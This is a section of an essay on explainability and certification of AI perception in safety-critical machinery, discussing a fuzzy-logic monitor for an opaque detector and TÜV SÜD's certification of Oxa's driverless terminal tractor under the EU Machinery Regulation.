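One compromise is to leave the detector opaque but make the software that supervises it readable. Salvi and Trapp (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built such a monitor with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. Suppose a rule reduces trust in the detector when rain is heavy and the person is far away. If "heavy rain" is true to degree 0.7 and "far away" to degree 0.4, a common convention is to apply the rule at the lower value, 0.4. An engineer can then see which conditions reduced the trust and by how much.

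Salvi and Trapp used the monitor to identify conditions in which the detector performed reliably, and wrote an assurance case that connects this evidence to the safety of the whole system. On their data set, the monitor improved safety more than existing monitors did while keeping the system available. However, the rules describe only when the detector fails, without identifying the features it relies on. If it relied on zebra crossings, the rules wouldn't show this unless somebody had included crossings among the conditions.

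### TÜV SÜD's approval of a driverless tractor

In December 2026, the British company Oxa announced that TÜV SÜD had certified its driverless terminal tractor, which moves trailers around ports and logistics yards. *Oxa autonomous tractor secures EU certification for AI safety* (Browning, 2026) reports that the tractor uses AI to detect obstacles and avoid collisions, and that it is the first machine TÜV SÜD has certified in which AI performs safety functions. The AI's role is therefore much like that of a pedestrian detector in a car.

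TÜV SÜD made the assessment under the EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. Oxa's chief executive, Paul Newman, told Browning that from then on machinery that relies on machine learning for safety "can no longer be self-declared" by its manufacturer. A notified body has to assess it first. TÜV SÜD describes itself as the first notified body for the regulation.

According to Business Quarter's *British autonomous technology secures EU certification* (2026), TÜV SÜD examined the safety architecture, the use of AI in safety-related functions, and measures to protect the system from corruption. Browning lists perception, collision avoidance and cybersecurity. Neither mentions explanations, and the published accounts do not show whether Oxa submitted any. They also give no miss rates, test results or list of documents.

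Oxa promises on its web page *Self-driving vehicle technology for industrial autonomy* that "Every decision made by AI can be traced to our design decisions". This is marketing, and it does not refer to TÜV SÜD's assessment. Tracing a decision to design choices is also different from explaining the model. A developer could trace a failure to detect a person to the use of a certain training set and still not know which feature of the image caused the error.

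The website also describes fine-tuning the driving software for each new site with automatically generated data. Business Quarter notes that a certificate covers a specified vehicle configuration, but neither account makes clear whether Oxa may retrain the safety functions for another port without a new assessment. If it may, explanations of the certified network might not apply to the retrained one.

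Earlier approvals of similar vehicles are a little better documented. FERNRIDE (2025) announced that it was the first company to receive TÜV SÜD certification for an autonomous terminal tractor under the older Machinery Directive. TÜV SÜD (2025) described its work more cautiously, as an assessment of the safety and cybersecurity concept in preparation for further steps towards conformity. The assessment included a full hazard and risk analysis and a check of the functional safety concept against ISO 13849, a standard for machine controls. EVMagz reports that another company, Embotech, has a TÜV SÜD certificate covering functional safety, electrical safety, electromagnetic compatibility and cybersecurity.

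Machinery assessors are familiar with all of these subjects, and explanations are not among them. But short announcements rarely list the evidence behind a certificate, so the material on perception could have included an explanation. The announcement therefore doesn't show that assessors can approve AI without explanations, although SMIRK's team wrote a safety case without any. To settle the question, Oxa or TÜV SÜD would have to publish the safety argument for the tractor's obstacle detector, with the evidence for each claim.
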